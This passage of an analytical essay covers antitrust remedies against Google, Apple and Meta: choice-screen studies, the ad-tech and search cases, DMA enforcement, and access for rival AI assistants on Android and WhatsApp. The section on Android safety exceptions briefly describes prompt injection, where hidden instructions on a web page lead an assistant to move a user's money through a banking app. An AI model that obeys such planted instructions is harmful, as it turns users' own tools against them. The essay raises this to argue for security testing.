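|---|---|---|---|
| EU browser screen, 2010 | Internet Explorer | −2.1 points | Vasquez Duque |
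| EEA changes on Android, from 2019 | Google Search | less than −1 point | Decarolis and colleagues |
| Russian remedy, 2017 | Google Search | more than −10 points | Decarolis and colleagues |
| Turkish contract changes, 2020 | Google Search | more than −10 points | Decarolis and colleagues |
| DMA, 2024 | Google Search | −0.6 points | Vasquez Duque |
| DMA, 2024 | Chrome | −1.8 points | Vasquez Duque |

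The DMA estimates run only to early 2025, and critics say the gatekeepers have not complied properly, so a better choice screen might have a larger effect.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger number. It compares daily use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From 15 months after the DMA took effect, use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Apple showed its screen to existing users, whereas Google showed its screen mainly on new phones, which probably explains much of the difference. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox and supplied the data.

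These results are compatible with those in the table. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on iPhones across the EU over the four years studied, so its use could double with little effect on the share of Apple's Safari or of Chrome. Mozilla says in *Six Million Selections Later* that people have picked Firefox on a DMA screen more than six million times, and that they are five times as likely to stay as other new users. People who pick a minor browser from a list are probably keener on it to begin with, so the screen may not have made them loyal. Still, a few hundred thousand extra users can matter a great deal to a small company, even if they barely change the market leader's share.

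### Preference or ignorance

Vasquez Duque thinks choice screens fail because most people prefer Google. The low switching rates fit this view, but they would also be low if people had never tried another search engine. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, 96% of whom did most of their searching with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

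Researchers asked one group to choose a default search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users in this group switched to Bing. The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, after which participants had to make a free choice. Of the Google users offered $10, 58% switched, and a third of these then chose to keep Bing. That is about 19% of the Google users offered $10, some 16 times the rate in the group that was only asked to choose. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

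A third group was offered $10 to change their default to Bing for two days, and 81% accepted. Nobody told them to change back, and two months later 46% of those who had accepted were still using Bing. When Allcott and colleagues asked why, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered. So defaults work partly through inattention, but they also affect which product people get to know.

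Allcott and colleagues then simulated several remedies in a model based on these results. A choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's share by 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39 points, but would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back. Making Bing the default at first and showing a choice screen later would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. No authority seems to have tried this.

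The participants were better educated than the average American, and the experiment did not cover phones, where switching may be harder. Microsoft supplied data, three of the five economists used to work for its research arm, and a fourth has consulted for Google. The simulated effects of the remedies are less certain than the observed behaviour because they depend on the model.

### AI assistants as defaults

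Companies already pay for default positions for AI. In the American search case, a Google executive testified in April 2025 that since January the company had been paying Samsung a fixed monthly sum per device and a share of advertising revenue to preinstall its Gemini assistant. An executive of the AI search company Perplexity testified that Google's contract had kept Motorola from making Perplexity the default assistant on its phones. That September the judge barred exclusive contracts for Gemini but let Google keep paying for placement. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would be the basis of a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri. A choice screen would do little about such an arrangement, since users would see only Apple's name.

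An early default may be worth more for an AI assistant than for a search engine. Assistants remember earlier conversations and connect to email and calendars, so leaving one is likely to become harder over time, whereas Allcott and colleagues found that switching costs in search were negligible. The case for worrying less is that OpenAI's ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users before any major phone maker built it in, so people will evidently download an assistant if it is much better than what they have. But the preinstalled assistants were poor then, and the gap has since narrowed.

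The DMA's duty to offer a choice covers virtual assistants as well as search engines and browsers, but only those the Commission has designated, and its first list in 2023 included no assistants. A separate DMA decision of July 2026 deals with rival assistants' access to Android. If the Commission extends choice screens to assistants, it will have to decide who may appear on them. Google's conditions for search engines cover language support, a free app in the Play Store and technical files, but not accuracy or safety. For its current DMA screens, Google ranks eligible apps by number of installations, which would reward developers for gaining users quickly when applied to assistants. The Commission could require safety tests for a place on the screen, but if the gatekeeper ran the tests, it would have a new way to keep rivals out.

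## Google's advertising technology and the question of a break-up

In the Shopping and Android cases, the Commission told Google to run its businesses differently but did not break them up. The advertising technology case (AT.40670) is the first Google case in which the Commission has said that only a sale seems likely to solve the problem. American judges considered ordering a sale in two cases, one over advertising and one over search, and refused both times. In the search case, the US government also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI developers, including Anthropic, but later dropped the proposal.

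### The chain between advertiser and publisher

When a reader opens a newspaper's website, an auction held while the page loads often decides which banner ad appears. Advertisers bid through a buying tool, which decides how much to offer. The newspaper uses a publisher ad server, which manages its advertising space and picks the winning ad. Between the two, an ad exchange collects bids from many buying tools. Google owns products at all three stages: the buying tools Google Ads and DV360, the exchange AdX, and the ad server DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), which came with its purchase of the company DoubleClick in 2008.

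A company in this position can steer sales to its own exchange from either the selling or the buying side. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025), Google did so on the selling side by using DFP to inform AdX in advance of the best rival bid, and on the buying side by having Google Ads mostly avoid rival exchanges.

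Suppose a newspaper is selling a thousand views of a banner, with each bid stated as the amount the newspaper would receive after fees. The best bid from a rival exchange is €5. A shoe shop that buys through Google Ads would bid up to €7. Without knowing the rival bid, the shop might offer €6 to be fairly sure of winning. If AdX knows the rival bid, it can win with €5.01, and the newspaper receives 99 cents less. Now suppose the shop would bid no more than €5.50 and offers €4.50 without knowing the rival bid. The rival exchange would win this auction, but if AdX knows the rival bid, it can win with €5.01. The newspaper then gains a cent, and the rival exchange loses the sale and its fee.

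The second practice matters because of fees. AdX charged about 20% for over a decade, according to PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* (2026). At that rate, the shop pays €6.26 to deliver €5.01 to the newspaper, and AdX keeps €1.25. An exchange that charged 10% could deliver the same sum for €5.57, but it can't if Google Ads doesn't send the shop's bid there.

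Publishers tried to get around this with header bidding, which is code on the page that collects bids from several exchanges before the space is offered to Google. But Google's ad server still received those bids, so AdX could outbid the best of them by a penny, an advantage known as Last Look. From 2019, Google's Unified Pricing Rules also stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges, which had been one of their few defences (Kirkwood 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*).

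### The European case and Google's offer

The Commission opened its investigation on 22 June 2021 (Euronews, *EU launches antitrust probe into Google's digital ad tech practices*, 2021), shortly after the French competition authority had decided a case about Google's advertising tools. The Commission sent Google a statement of objections in June 2023, and Google replied that December. The complainants included the European Publishers Council, which represents large media companies, and Equativ, a rival in advertising technology.

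On 5 September 2025, after a 50-month investigation, the Commission found that Google had abused its dominance in publisher ad servers and ad-buying tools since at least 2014, and fined it €2.95 billion. News outlets had reported a few days earlier that the Commission was holding back the decision during trade talks with the United States, according to Macfarlanes' *Google AdTech case highlights growing politicisation of competition enforcement*. Google called the fine unjustified and said it would appeal (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*). Campaigners have since estimated Google's EU revenue at about €288 million a day, which would make the fine roughly ten days' revenue.

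The Commission ordered Google to stop favouring AdX and to end the conflicts of interest that come from serving both sides of a sale while running the exchange between them. It gave Google 60 days to propose how. Its preliminary view was that only the sale of part of Google's services would be enough, but it wanted to hear from Google first. Chilling Competition's *Google AdTech towards an ad hoc procedure* (2025), a commentary on a competition law blog, welcomes this as a more structured way of designing a remedy, since simply ordering a company to stop, or to treat rivals equally, no longer works. The Shopping case supports that view, because the Commission let Google choose the technical means there and was still arguing about the result years later.

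The plan Google submitted in November 2025 did not include a sale. According to PPC Land, Google offered to make AdX's real-time bids available to rival ad servers, drop the Unified Pricing Rules, and not rebuild Last Look. An independent trustee would monitor these commitments for three years. The Commission sent questions about the plan to hundreds of companies and organisations. Damien Geradin, a lawyer who has represented the European Publishers Council, called the proposals "entirely useless".

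In March 2026 the Commission extended the deadline for Google's measures because it needed more time to study the plan. Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement* (2026) reports that it had still given no date for a decision by early September. President Trump had threatened retaliation over the fine, and campaigners told Euractiv that fear of American tariffs was holding the Commission back. A spokesperson said only that the European procedure is independent of the American one. At the growth rate METR currently estimates, the time horizon of AI systems would have grown about tenfold in the year after the fine, while the Commission was still considering what further action to take.

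### The American ruling on ad tech

The US Justice Department sued Google over the same business in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised publisher ad servers and ad exchanges, and had unlawfully tied the two together. She rejected a further claim about ad networks, through which advertisers buy space on many websites, because the government had not proved that they formed a separate market. In its decision five months later, the Commission defined a wider market, covering both ad networks and buying tools such as DV360, and found Google dominant in it.

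The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides auctions in DFP, and sell the rest of DFP if competition did not recover. Judge Brinkema refused on 2 September 2026. Her opinion, made public two weeks later, describes a break-up as "neither realistic nor needed".

According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and that sharing data and opening Google's systems to rivals would achieve the same end. She agreed with Google that courts do not order sales in tying cases, and counted the lack of a ready buyer against the government. Montoya replies that potential buyers had testified to their interest but could hardly commit before examining the business, which seems right. The complexity is harder to judge from outside, but PPC Land reports that Google had once studied turning DFP into a standalone product.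 Brinkema also thought AI might threaten the stability and growth of ordinary web advertising, which made a forced sale look less wise.

Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the main header bidding system, and let publishers take their data to other ad servers. It must drop the Unified Pricing Rules, and must not bring back Last Look or let Google Ads favour Google's own exchange. The order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted, and does not require Google to share data or work with rivals on DV360, the tool that large advertisers use. A technical committee will help supervise compliance. The lawyer Fayrouze Masmi-Dazi thinks the committee and the possibility of extending the order could give Google a reason to comply (Journal du Net, *Procès Google adtech*, 2026).

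The Justice Department praised the changes the court ordered but left open whether it would appeal the refusal to break up Google's advertising technology business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American agencies have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

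### Chrome, chatbots and the search case

The Justice Department had sued Google over search in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly with exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021. The government then asked for many remedies, and Mehta ruled on them on 2 September 2025.

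| Government's request | Judge Mehta's ruling |
|---|---|
| Sell the Chrome browser | Refused |
| Sell Android if other remedies failed | Refused |
| Stop paying for default placement | Refused, but exclusive contracts banned |
| Share search and advertising data with rivals | Granted in part, without the advertising data |
| Show choice screens | Refused |
| Keep the order in force for ten years | Six years |

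Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case. No witness at the 2023 trial had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but two years later AI companies had raised huge sums and many people were using chatbots to find information. This mattered most for the question of whether to ban Google's payments for placement. Mehta thought well-funded AI companies might outbid Google, and feared that a ban would hurt the phone makers and browser companies that rely partly on Google's money. The ban on exclusive contracts also covers the Gemini app because of the growth of generative AI, and AI developers may qualify for the search data that Google has to share.

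AI played a smaller part in Mehta's refusal to order a sale of Chrome. Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts, and American courts want a strong causal link between the offence and the monopoly before they order a sale. Mehta also thought a sale would be messy and risky.

Montoya argues that Mehta has turned out to be wrong about AI, because Google has used its own models to strengthen its search engine. This is a fair objection to the view that chatbots will erode Google's position from outside, since Google has one of the three strongest public models and can show that model's answers on a results page that most people already visit. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google much more seriously than Bing ever did, so Mehta was probably right that the market had changed and too confident about whom the change would favour.

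In December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Both appeals went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which could still revive the request to make Google sell Chrome.

### The stakes in AI companies

The government's first list of remedies, in November 2024, went further and would have required Google to sell its holdings in companies whose AI products compete with search. This mainly concerned Anthropic, in which Google had invested about $3 billion and held about 14% of the shares. The government reasoned that Google could otherwise gain influence over the companies most likely to challenge it.

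Anthropic objected in February 2025, telling the court that losing Google as an investor would give OpenAI and its partner Microsoft an advantage. In March the government withdrew the request. It said evidence from AI companies showed a risk of unintended consequences in a developing market, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. A new administration had taken office since the original request, but it still demanded that Google sell Chrome, so the change of government doesn't fully explain the withdrawal.

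Anthropic had an obvious interest in keeping Google as an investor, but its argument had merit. A forced sale of a large block of shares would probably have lowered the price at which Anthropic could raise money when it needed capital for computing. The danger from the stake also seemed limited, because Google had no votes and no board seat. But Google profits if Anthropic does well, which may make Google less eager to compete with it, and Google can influence Anthropic without votes because it also sells the company computing power. Merger authorities have examined the stake under a different test.

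### Selling a business or supervising it

The main argument for a structural remedy is that it changes the owner's incentives. If Google sold AdX, its ad server would have no particular reason to favour that exchange, and nobody would need to check millions of auctions for signs of favouritism. Google's record strengthens the argument. The government told Brinkema that Google had repeatedly replaced one way of favouring itself with another, and that it had broken remedies in other countries. Brinkema gave this little weight, reasoning that courts do not order sales to guarantee that a monopolist loses the incentive to offend again.

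The arguments against a sale are mostly practical. Google says it could make most of its proposed changes to its advertising tools within a year, while a sale would take several years. A sale is also hard to undo if the company wins its appeal, so a court may hesitate to enforce one until the appeals are over. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split in two, and an appeals court overturned the order a year later, before the split had happened. A sale also does not always end court supervision. After the telephone company AT&T gave up its local networks in 1984, a judge spent more than a decade overseeing the settlement.

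The choice of buyer can also be a problem. An OpenAI executive testified in 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome, and the AI search company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for it. A sale to OpenAI would have transferred an important route to users from one frontier AI developer to another, which might have increased competition in search without reducing concentration in AI.

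A sale seems most useful where the conflict of interest recurs in every transaction and is hard for outsiders to see, as in advertising auctions. The case for a sale is weaker when the abuse is a contract, because a judge can read a contract and ban it. A preinstallation deal for an AI assistant is closer to the contract case. A cloud provider that divides scarce chips between its own AI laboratory and rival developers is closer to the auction case, since a rival that waits longer for computing power may never know why.

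### Why the Commission rarely orders a sale

EU law has expressly allowed structural remedies for abuse since 2004, but it gives preference to behavioural ones. Changing a company's structure is proportionate only if that structure itself creates a substantial risk of lasting or repeated infringement, which is presumably why the Commission calls Google's conflicts of interest "inherent". Most abuses, such as exclusive contracts or unfair ranking, do not easily meet this test, because the company could stop them without selling part of its business.

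The law firm Loyens & Loeff counts only two earlier cases in which the Commission imposed structural remedies. In one, the Austrian waste company ARA offered to give up part of its collection network in return for a lower fine in 2016. In the other, the energy companies ENI and RWE sold gas pipelines under commitments they had proposed. The Commission has therefore never forced a dominant company to sell a business against its will. The power may still have had more effect than this record suggests, because companies that face a serious threat of a sale have a reason to offer one on their own terms.

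Google is a harder case than any of these because its exchange serves customers worldwide. The Commission would have to order a sale with effects far outside Europe, or make Google separate a European version from a system it describes as closely integrated. Kirkwood points out that Brinkema's view of that integration makes a European sale more difficult to justify. The American judgment does not bind the Commission, but Google's lawyers can now cite a case in which a judge found that Google had broken the law and that rules on its conduct were enough. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that Teresa Ribera, the competition chief, repeated in October 2025 that Google had to remove its conflicts of interest. If the Commission concludes that Google's plan does not do so, it will have to either impose stricter rules or order a sale against a company's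 will for the first time.

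## Apple's App Store and the Digital Markets Act

Until 2024, Apple barred iPhone apps from telling users that a subscription cost less on the developer's website. The Commission has pursued this practice twice, first as an abuse of dominance and then under the DMA. The two cases allow a fairly direct comparison between a law that requires proof of abuse and one that sets duties in advance. The DMA also matters to AI developers because the Commission has used it to open Android phones to rival AI assistants.

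### Spotify's complaint

Developers who sell digital content inside an iPhone app normally pay Apple a commission of 30% or 15%. Spotify, which competes with Apple Music, could charge less on its website and tell customers so by email. But Apple's "anti-steering" rules banned any button, link or message in the app that pointed to the cheaper offer.

Spotify complained to the European Commission about Apple in March 2019. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 4 March 2024* (2024), the Commission opened proceedings in June 2020 and sent Apple a statement of objections in April 2021. In February 2023 it replaced that statement with a narrower one, limited to the anti-steering rules. It issued its decision five years after the complaint and found that the abuse began in June 2015.

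The Commission defined the market as the distribution of music streaming apps to iPhone and iPad users, which gave Apple a 100% share. It found that the rules were unfair trading conditions because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, they were neither necessary nor proportionate to protect Apple's commercial interests. Vestager, then competition commissioner, said that millions of people had paid two or three euros a month too much (Fortune, 2024). Apple replied that the Commission had found no credible evidence of consumer harm. The price difference existed, but it doesn't show how many people would have left the app to save money.

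The Commission's usual method, which starts from the sales affected, produced a fine of €40,984,000, including a 20% increase because Apple had supplied incorrect information. The Commission added a lump sum of €1.8 billion, about 44 times that amount, as a deterrent.

Apple then let music apps in the EEA link to their own websites, but charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a click and kept charging commission when the subscription renewed. On a €10 subscription, Apple received €2.70 instead of €3. The developer also had to pay for payment processing, so the link saved it almost nothing. Apple challenged the fine at the General Court in May 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Challenges $2 Billion EU Antitrust Fine Over Spotify Complaint* (2024).

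### Why the EU set rules in advance

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, examined 37 antitrust cases from 2010 to 2017 in *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020). It found that investigations took about four years on average, and in several cases up to eight. Companies caused part of the delay, sometimes by answering requests for information many months late. Meanwhile, rivals could lose most of their revenue or leave the market.

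The auditors concluded that the Commission's decisions addressed the competition problems but might come too late in digital markets. Outside merger control, the Commission could act only after a problem had appeared. It did not use interim measures between 2004 and October 2019, partly because it feared they would slow the main case. It imposed €28.5 billion in fines over ten years without evaluating whether they were an effective deterrent.

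The Commission proposed the DMA in December 2020, a month after the auditors' report. The report came too late to have caused the proposal, but both addressed the same delays. The Commission also handles few cases, with 225 enforcement decisions adopted between May 2004 and August 2024, or about 11 a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024).

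Besides being slow, EU antitrust enforcement often failed to achieve its aims. A study for the Commission, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, covered all 108 non-cartel decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examined twelve cases closely. Companies had fully carried out most remedies, but fewer than half of the remedies were effective, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies* (2025) reports. The study judged each remedy against the aim stated in the Commission's decision, so a remedy meant only to stop a practice counted as effective once the company had stopped. This standard is fairly generous, so the low success rate is hard to dismiss. The study recommended more structural remedies, more interim measures and faster proceedings. The DMA mainly makes cases faster and easier to prove, but it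 still relies on ordering companies to act differently.

### Designation, duties and penalties

A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it meets three tests. It must have annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. It must offer a listed service, such as an app store or operating system, in at least three member states. That service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, normally for three years running.

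The company can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a smaller company after a market investigation. In April 2025 the Commission removed Facebook Marketplace from the list because it had fewer than 10,000 business users. In February 2026 it decided not to designate Apple Maps, which relatively few people in the EU use. Apple contested the designation of the App Store and iOS, but the General Court dismissed the challenge in July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

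A gatekeeper has six months after designation to comply with the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7 of the DMA. If it is unclear what an Article 6 duty requires in practice, the Commission can adopt a specification decision, which lists the measures the company must take. The Commission has six months to do so and cannot impose a fine in these proceedings.

The maximum fine for breaking a duty is the same as under Article 102 and doubles for a repeated offence. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties until the gatekeeper complies, and it can consider structural remedies after three findings of non-compliance within eight years.

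### The App Store case under the DMA

Article 5(4) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let developers promote offers to users and conclude contracts with them free of charge. Apple had to comply from 7 March 2024. It offered developers a choice between its old terms, which still banned steering, and new terms, which allowed a single link to the developer's website. Apple charged up to 17% on purchases made within seven days of a click, and 50 cents a year for each installation above one million. Users saw a warning at every click that they were no longer dealing with Apple.

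The European Commission opened proceedings on 25 March 2024 and found Apple in breach on 23 April 2025. Apple argued that its old and new terms should be judged together, since any developer who wanted to steer users could choose the new terms. The Commission replied that each set had to comply, and that the choice wasn't neutral because the new terms carried extra costs. The Commission did not have to define a market or prove that consumers paid more. Its decision in *Case DMA.100109* (2025) states that it had no duty to investigate the effects of the breach, even when judging how serious the breach was.

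| | Article 102 | DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Apps covered | Music streaming | All App Store apps |
| Proof required | Market, dominance and abuse | Breach of a gatekeeper's duty |
| From opening to decision | 44 months | 13 months |
| Fine | €1.84 billion | €500 million |
| Order | Remove the anti-steering rules | Let developers steer users freely and without charge |
| Appeal to the General Court | Filed in May 2024 | Filed in July 2025 |

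The table makes the DMA look slightly better than it should, because the Commission had spent years studying Apple's rules before it opened the second case. The fine was about 0.14% of Apple's worldwide turnover, and the Commission kept it low partly because the law was new. Apple said in its appeal that the decision and the fine went "far beyond what the law requires", according to Verdict.

### What Apple charges now

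Apple had 60 days to comply. It relaxed its restrictions on links but split its commission into several fees with new names. The Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* (2026) still rated Apple's compliance a failure in April 2026. The coalition is a lobby group whose members, including Spotify and the game company Epic, would gain from lower fees.

On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) announced a single set of terms for all developers in the EU, in force from 1 October. Larger developers pay 26% if they use Apple's payment system, 20% if they use another in-app system, and 15% if they link to a website. Apps installed from outside the App Store pay 5%. Apple says these terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission. A Commission spokesperson welcomed the terms but said officials would monitor how Apple applied them, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital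 Markets Act gains traction* (2026).

Eighteen organisations objected in an open letter that 15% "is not zero" (Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple's new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026)). The text of the 2025 decision seems to support them. It lets Apple charge for first bringing a customer to a developer, but not for later purchases by the developer's existing customers. A general commission on every linked purchase is hard to reconcile with that.

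Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* calculates that the earlier fees on linked purchases came to between 7% and 15%, so the new 15% rate equals the old maximum. It also notes that the Commission never imposed periodic penalties. Whether Apple's 26% is an increase depends on the developer. Those on the old terms paid 30%, while those on the alternative terms paid 20%, in some cases plus the charge per installation.

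The new terms took effect 17 months after the decision and almost 31 months after Apple's duty began. The Commission reached a decision faster under the DMA, but Apple then took longer to settle its fees than the Commission had taken to investigate them.

### Amazon's negotiated commitments

In 2022 the Commission ended two investigations of Amazon under Article 102 by accepting commitments instead of imposing a fine. The first, opened in July 2019, concerned Amazon's use of confidential data from independent sellers to run its own retail business. The second, opened in November 2020, concerned both the Buy Box, which shows one offer prominently on a product page, and the conditions for selling under the Prime label.

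Amazon promised not to use the sellers' data in this way and to treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box offer. It also agreed to show a second offer if it differed enough from the first in price or delivery, and to let Prime sellers choose their own delivery companies. The commitments last five or seven years, and an independent trustee monitors them. If Amazon breaks them, the Commission can fine it without proving an abuse.

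The first investigation took 41 months, so negotiation saved little time before the decision. It saved time afterwards, because Amazon had no reason to appeal against terms it had offered itself. However, sellers who wanted compensation were worse off, since they had no finding of abuse to rely on in court.

Apple also negotiated its 2026 terms, but with fewer safeguards. In Amazon's case, the Commission published the proposed commitments for comment and then adopted a formal decision that others could challenge, whereas Apple only announced its terms. Wolters Kluwer's article argues that rivals therefore have no decision to contest, and that nobody outside the talks can learn why the Commission accepted a fee. If the Commission settles a dispute over access for AI assistants this way, smaller developers may not know what they are entitled to.

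### Rival assistants on Android

Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same features of its operating system that its own services use. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones, on which Google reserves many of the most useful functions for its Gemini assistant. The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July, within the six-month limit.

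The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* divides into four groups. The first is about how a user starts an assistant, for example with a spoken phrase or by holding down the home button. The second is about context, such as what is on the screen or stored by other apps. The third lets an assistant act in other apps and change the phone's settings. The fourth gives it enough of the phone's computing resources to do all this.

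After the change, someone who prefers ChatGPT to Gemini could ask ChatGPT by voice to reorder groceries while the phone is locked. ChatGPT could open the shopping list in a hidden window, read it, switch to the supermarket's app and fill the basket. At present only Gemini can work across apps in this way. Google must also give rivals any new functions of these features as soon as its own services get them.

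Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake phrases at once. If the time horizon of AI systems kept growing at the rate METR currently estimates, it would increase about elevenfold by the first date and more than a hundredfold by the second. The assistants that receive this access will probably be able to do much more with it than those on the market when the Commission drafted the measures.

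*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the draft measures substantive and well targeted. A parallel decision gives search engines, including chatbots that search the web, access to some of Google's search data. Developers gain a great deal from both but must still persuade people to install their assistants.

The legal basis is not fully settled. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the General Court declined in July 2026 to rule on whether Article 6(7) is lawful because Apple had raised the point in a challenge to its designation. Apple has brought a separate case over how the Commission applies the article to iPhones. A judgment that narrowed the duty would also weaken the Android decision.

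### Cloud services and AI assistants as gatekeepers

The Commission designated no cloud service in 2023, although the DMA covers cloud computing. In November 2025 it opened market investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which do not meet the usual thresholds for designation. It aimed to decide within about a year whether they were still important gateways between businesses and users. In a third investigation, planned to last 18 months, it is examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

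A cloud provider designated as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) could not use confidential data from its business customers to compete with them, and could not make it unreasonably hard for them to switch. Both rules would help a developer that rents computing power from a company with its own AI models. But the DMA has no clear duty to share scarce chips fairly. Its rule on equal treatment covers ranking, and its rule on fair conditions of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. A provider could therefore keep the best chips for its own laboratory without obviously breaking either rule.

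Designating an AI assistant raises other problems. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Amazon's Alexa easily fits this definition. ChatGPT fits it better now that it can book, buy and operate other services than when it mainly answered questions. The Commission could also treat ChatGPT's search function as a search engine. OpenAI reported that the function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, well above the threshold of 45 million.

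Business users are harder to count. A shop that sells through ChatGPT probably qualifies, but a website whose text ChatGPT summarises may not. The case for designating an assistant early is that its users may soon find it hard to leave. But the leading assistants still overtake one another, and duties designed for settled platforms could burden a challenger to Google. Designation would also impose the interoperability duty on the assistant itself, so OpenAI might have to open functions of ChatGPT to rivals.

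### Room for safety measures

The DMA allows a gatekeeper to take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of its operating system or device, provided it justifies them. Apple has long defended its restrictions on security grounds, and told 9to5Mac that the 2025 decision threatened its users' privacy and security. The Commission objected to the warning Apple showed users who followed a link. Any such notice must now be neutral, rest on verifiable data and do no more than tell users that they are dealing with someone other than Apple.

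Other protections remain under the 2026 terms. Users under 18 need a parent's involvement before they buy through a link or an alternative payment system, and apps from the App Store may not send children under 13 to a website to pay. Apple worked with the Commission on both rules. It still checks every app distributed outside the App Store for serious threats. These measures address a specific danger and apply to every developer, whereas the warning at every link mostly discouraged people from buying elsewhere.

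The Android decision contains a similar compromise. Google may restrict five sensitive features, including control of other apps and access to the data they store, to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Google and independent certifiers will assess applicants, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this gives Google back some of the discretion that the April draft had removed.

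The objection is reasonable, since Google competes with the companies it will help to assess. But the features are risky enough to need some control. A malicious web page could contain hidden instructions that an assistant follows as if they came from its user, and if the assistant can operate a banking app, it could then send money to a thief. A standard that tests for this would fall well within the exception, provided that Google also applies it to Gemini.

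The exception is much less useful against dangers outside the phone. An assistant that helps someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon doesn't compromise the device, so Google could hardly refuse it access on grounds of integrity. Only the Commission can grant the DMA's separate exemption for public health and public security. A gatekeeper that thinks a rival's model is too dangerous would have to persuade officials to act under that exemption or another law, such as the AI Act. This prevents Google from using safety as a pretext, but it also leaves Google little power to stop a dangerous assistant, even though it has the most control over the phone.

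Timing may be a weakness even for the dangers the exception covers. Google must publish the final certification terms by 1 May 2027 and then assess each application within four weeks. That is probably enough time to check permissions and data handling, but it is short for testing how an assistant behaves over long tasks in other people's apps. Developers can also replace the model behind an assistant without changing the app. Unless the terms require a new assessment when this happens, a certificate could soon apply to a system that nobody has tested.

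## Meta, WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

The DMA duties that opened Android to rival assistants did not help when Meta removed those assistants from WhatsApp. According to *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, the DMA requires WhatsApp to work with other messaging services, but AI assistants are not messaging services, and none of the law's other duties fits the case. The Commission therefore relied on Article 102 in case AT.41034. Because an ordinary abuse case would have taken years, it also used its power to impose interim measures, for only the second time under the present rules.

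### The ban and the Italian order

Companies use the WhatsApp Business API to connect their own systems to WhatsApp. An airline, for example, can use it to send boarding passes and answer customers. Makers of AI assistants used it to give their assistants WhatsApp numbers, so people could message them as they would a friend. OpenAI reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*. Smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke were also available on WhatsApp.

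On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar providers whose main service was AI from its WhatsApp interface, as Pinsent Masons' *Messaging platform faces EU antitrust scrutiny over AI restrictions* explains. The ban covered ChatGPT but not, for example, an airline's customer service bot. It applied to new providers at once and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, after which Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp. OpenAI and Microsoft said they would withdraw theirs. The developer of Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish rival complained to the Commission, according to GDN Online.

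The Italian competition authority acted first, extending an existing investigation of Meta to the new terms. About a month later, on 24 December 2025, it imposed interim measures, three weeks before the ban applied to existing providers. Meta complied by allowing rival assistants on WhatsApp in Italy for a fee. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* reports that Brazil's authority issued an order on 12 January 2026, but a federal court soon suspended it at Meta's request.

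### Six months to an order

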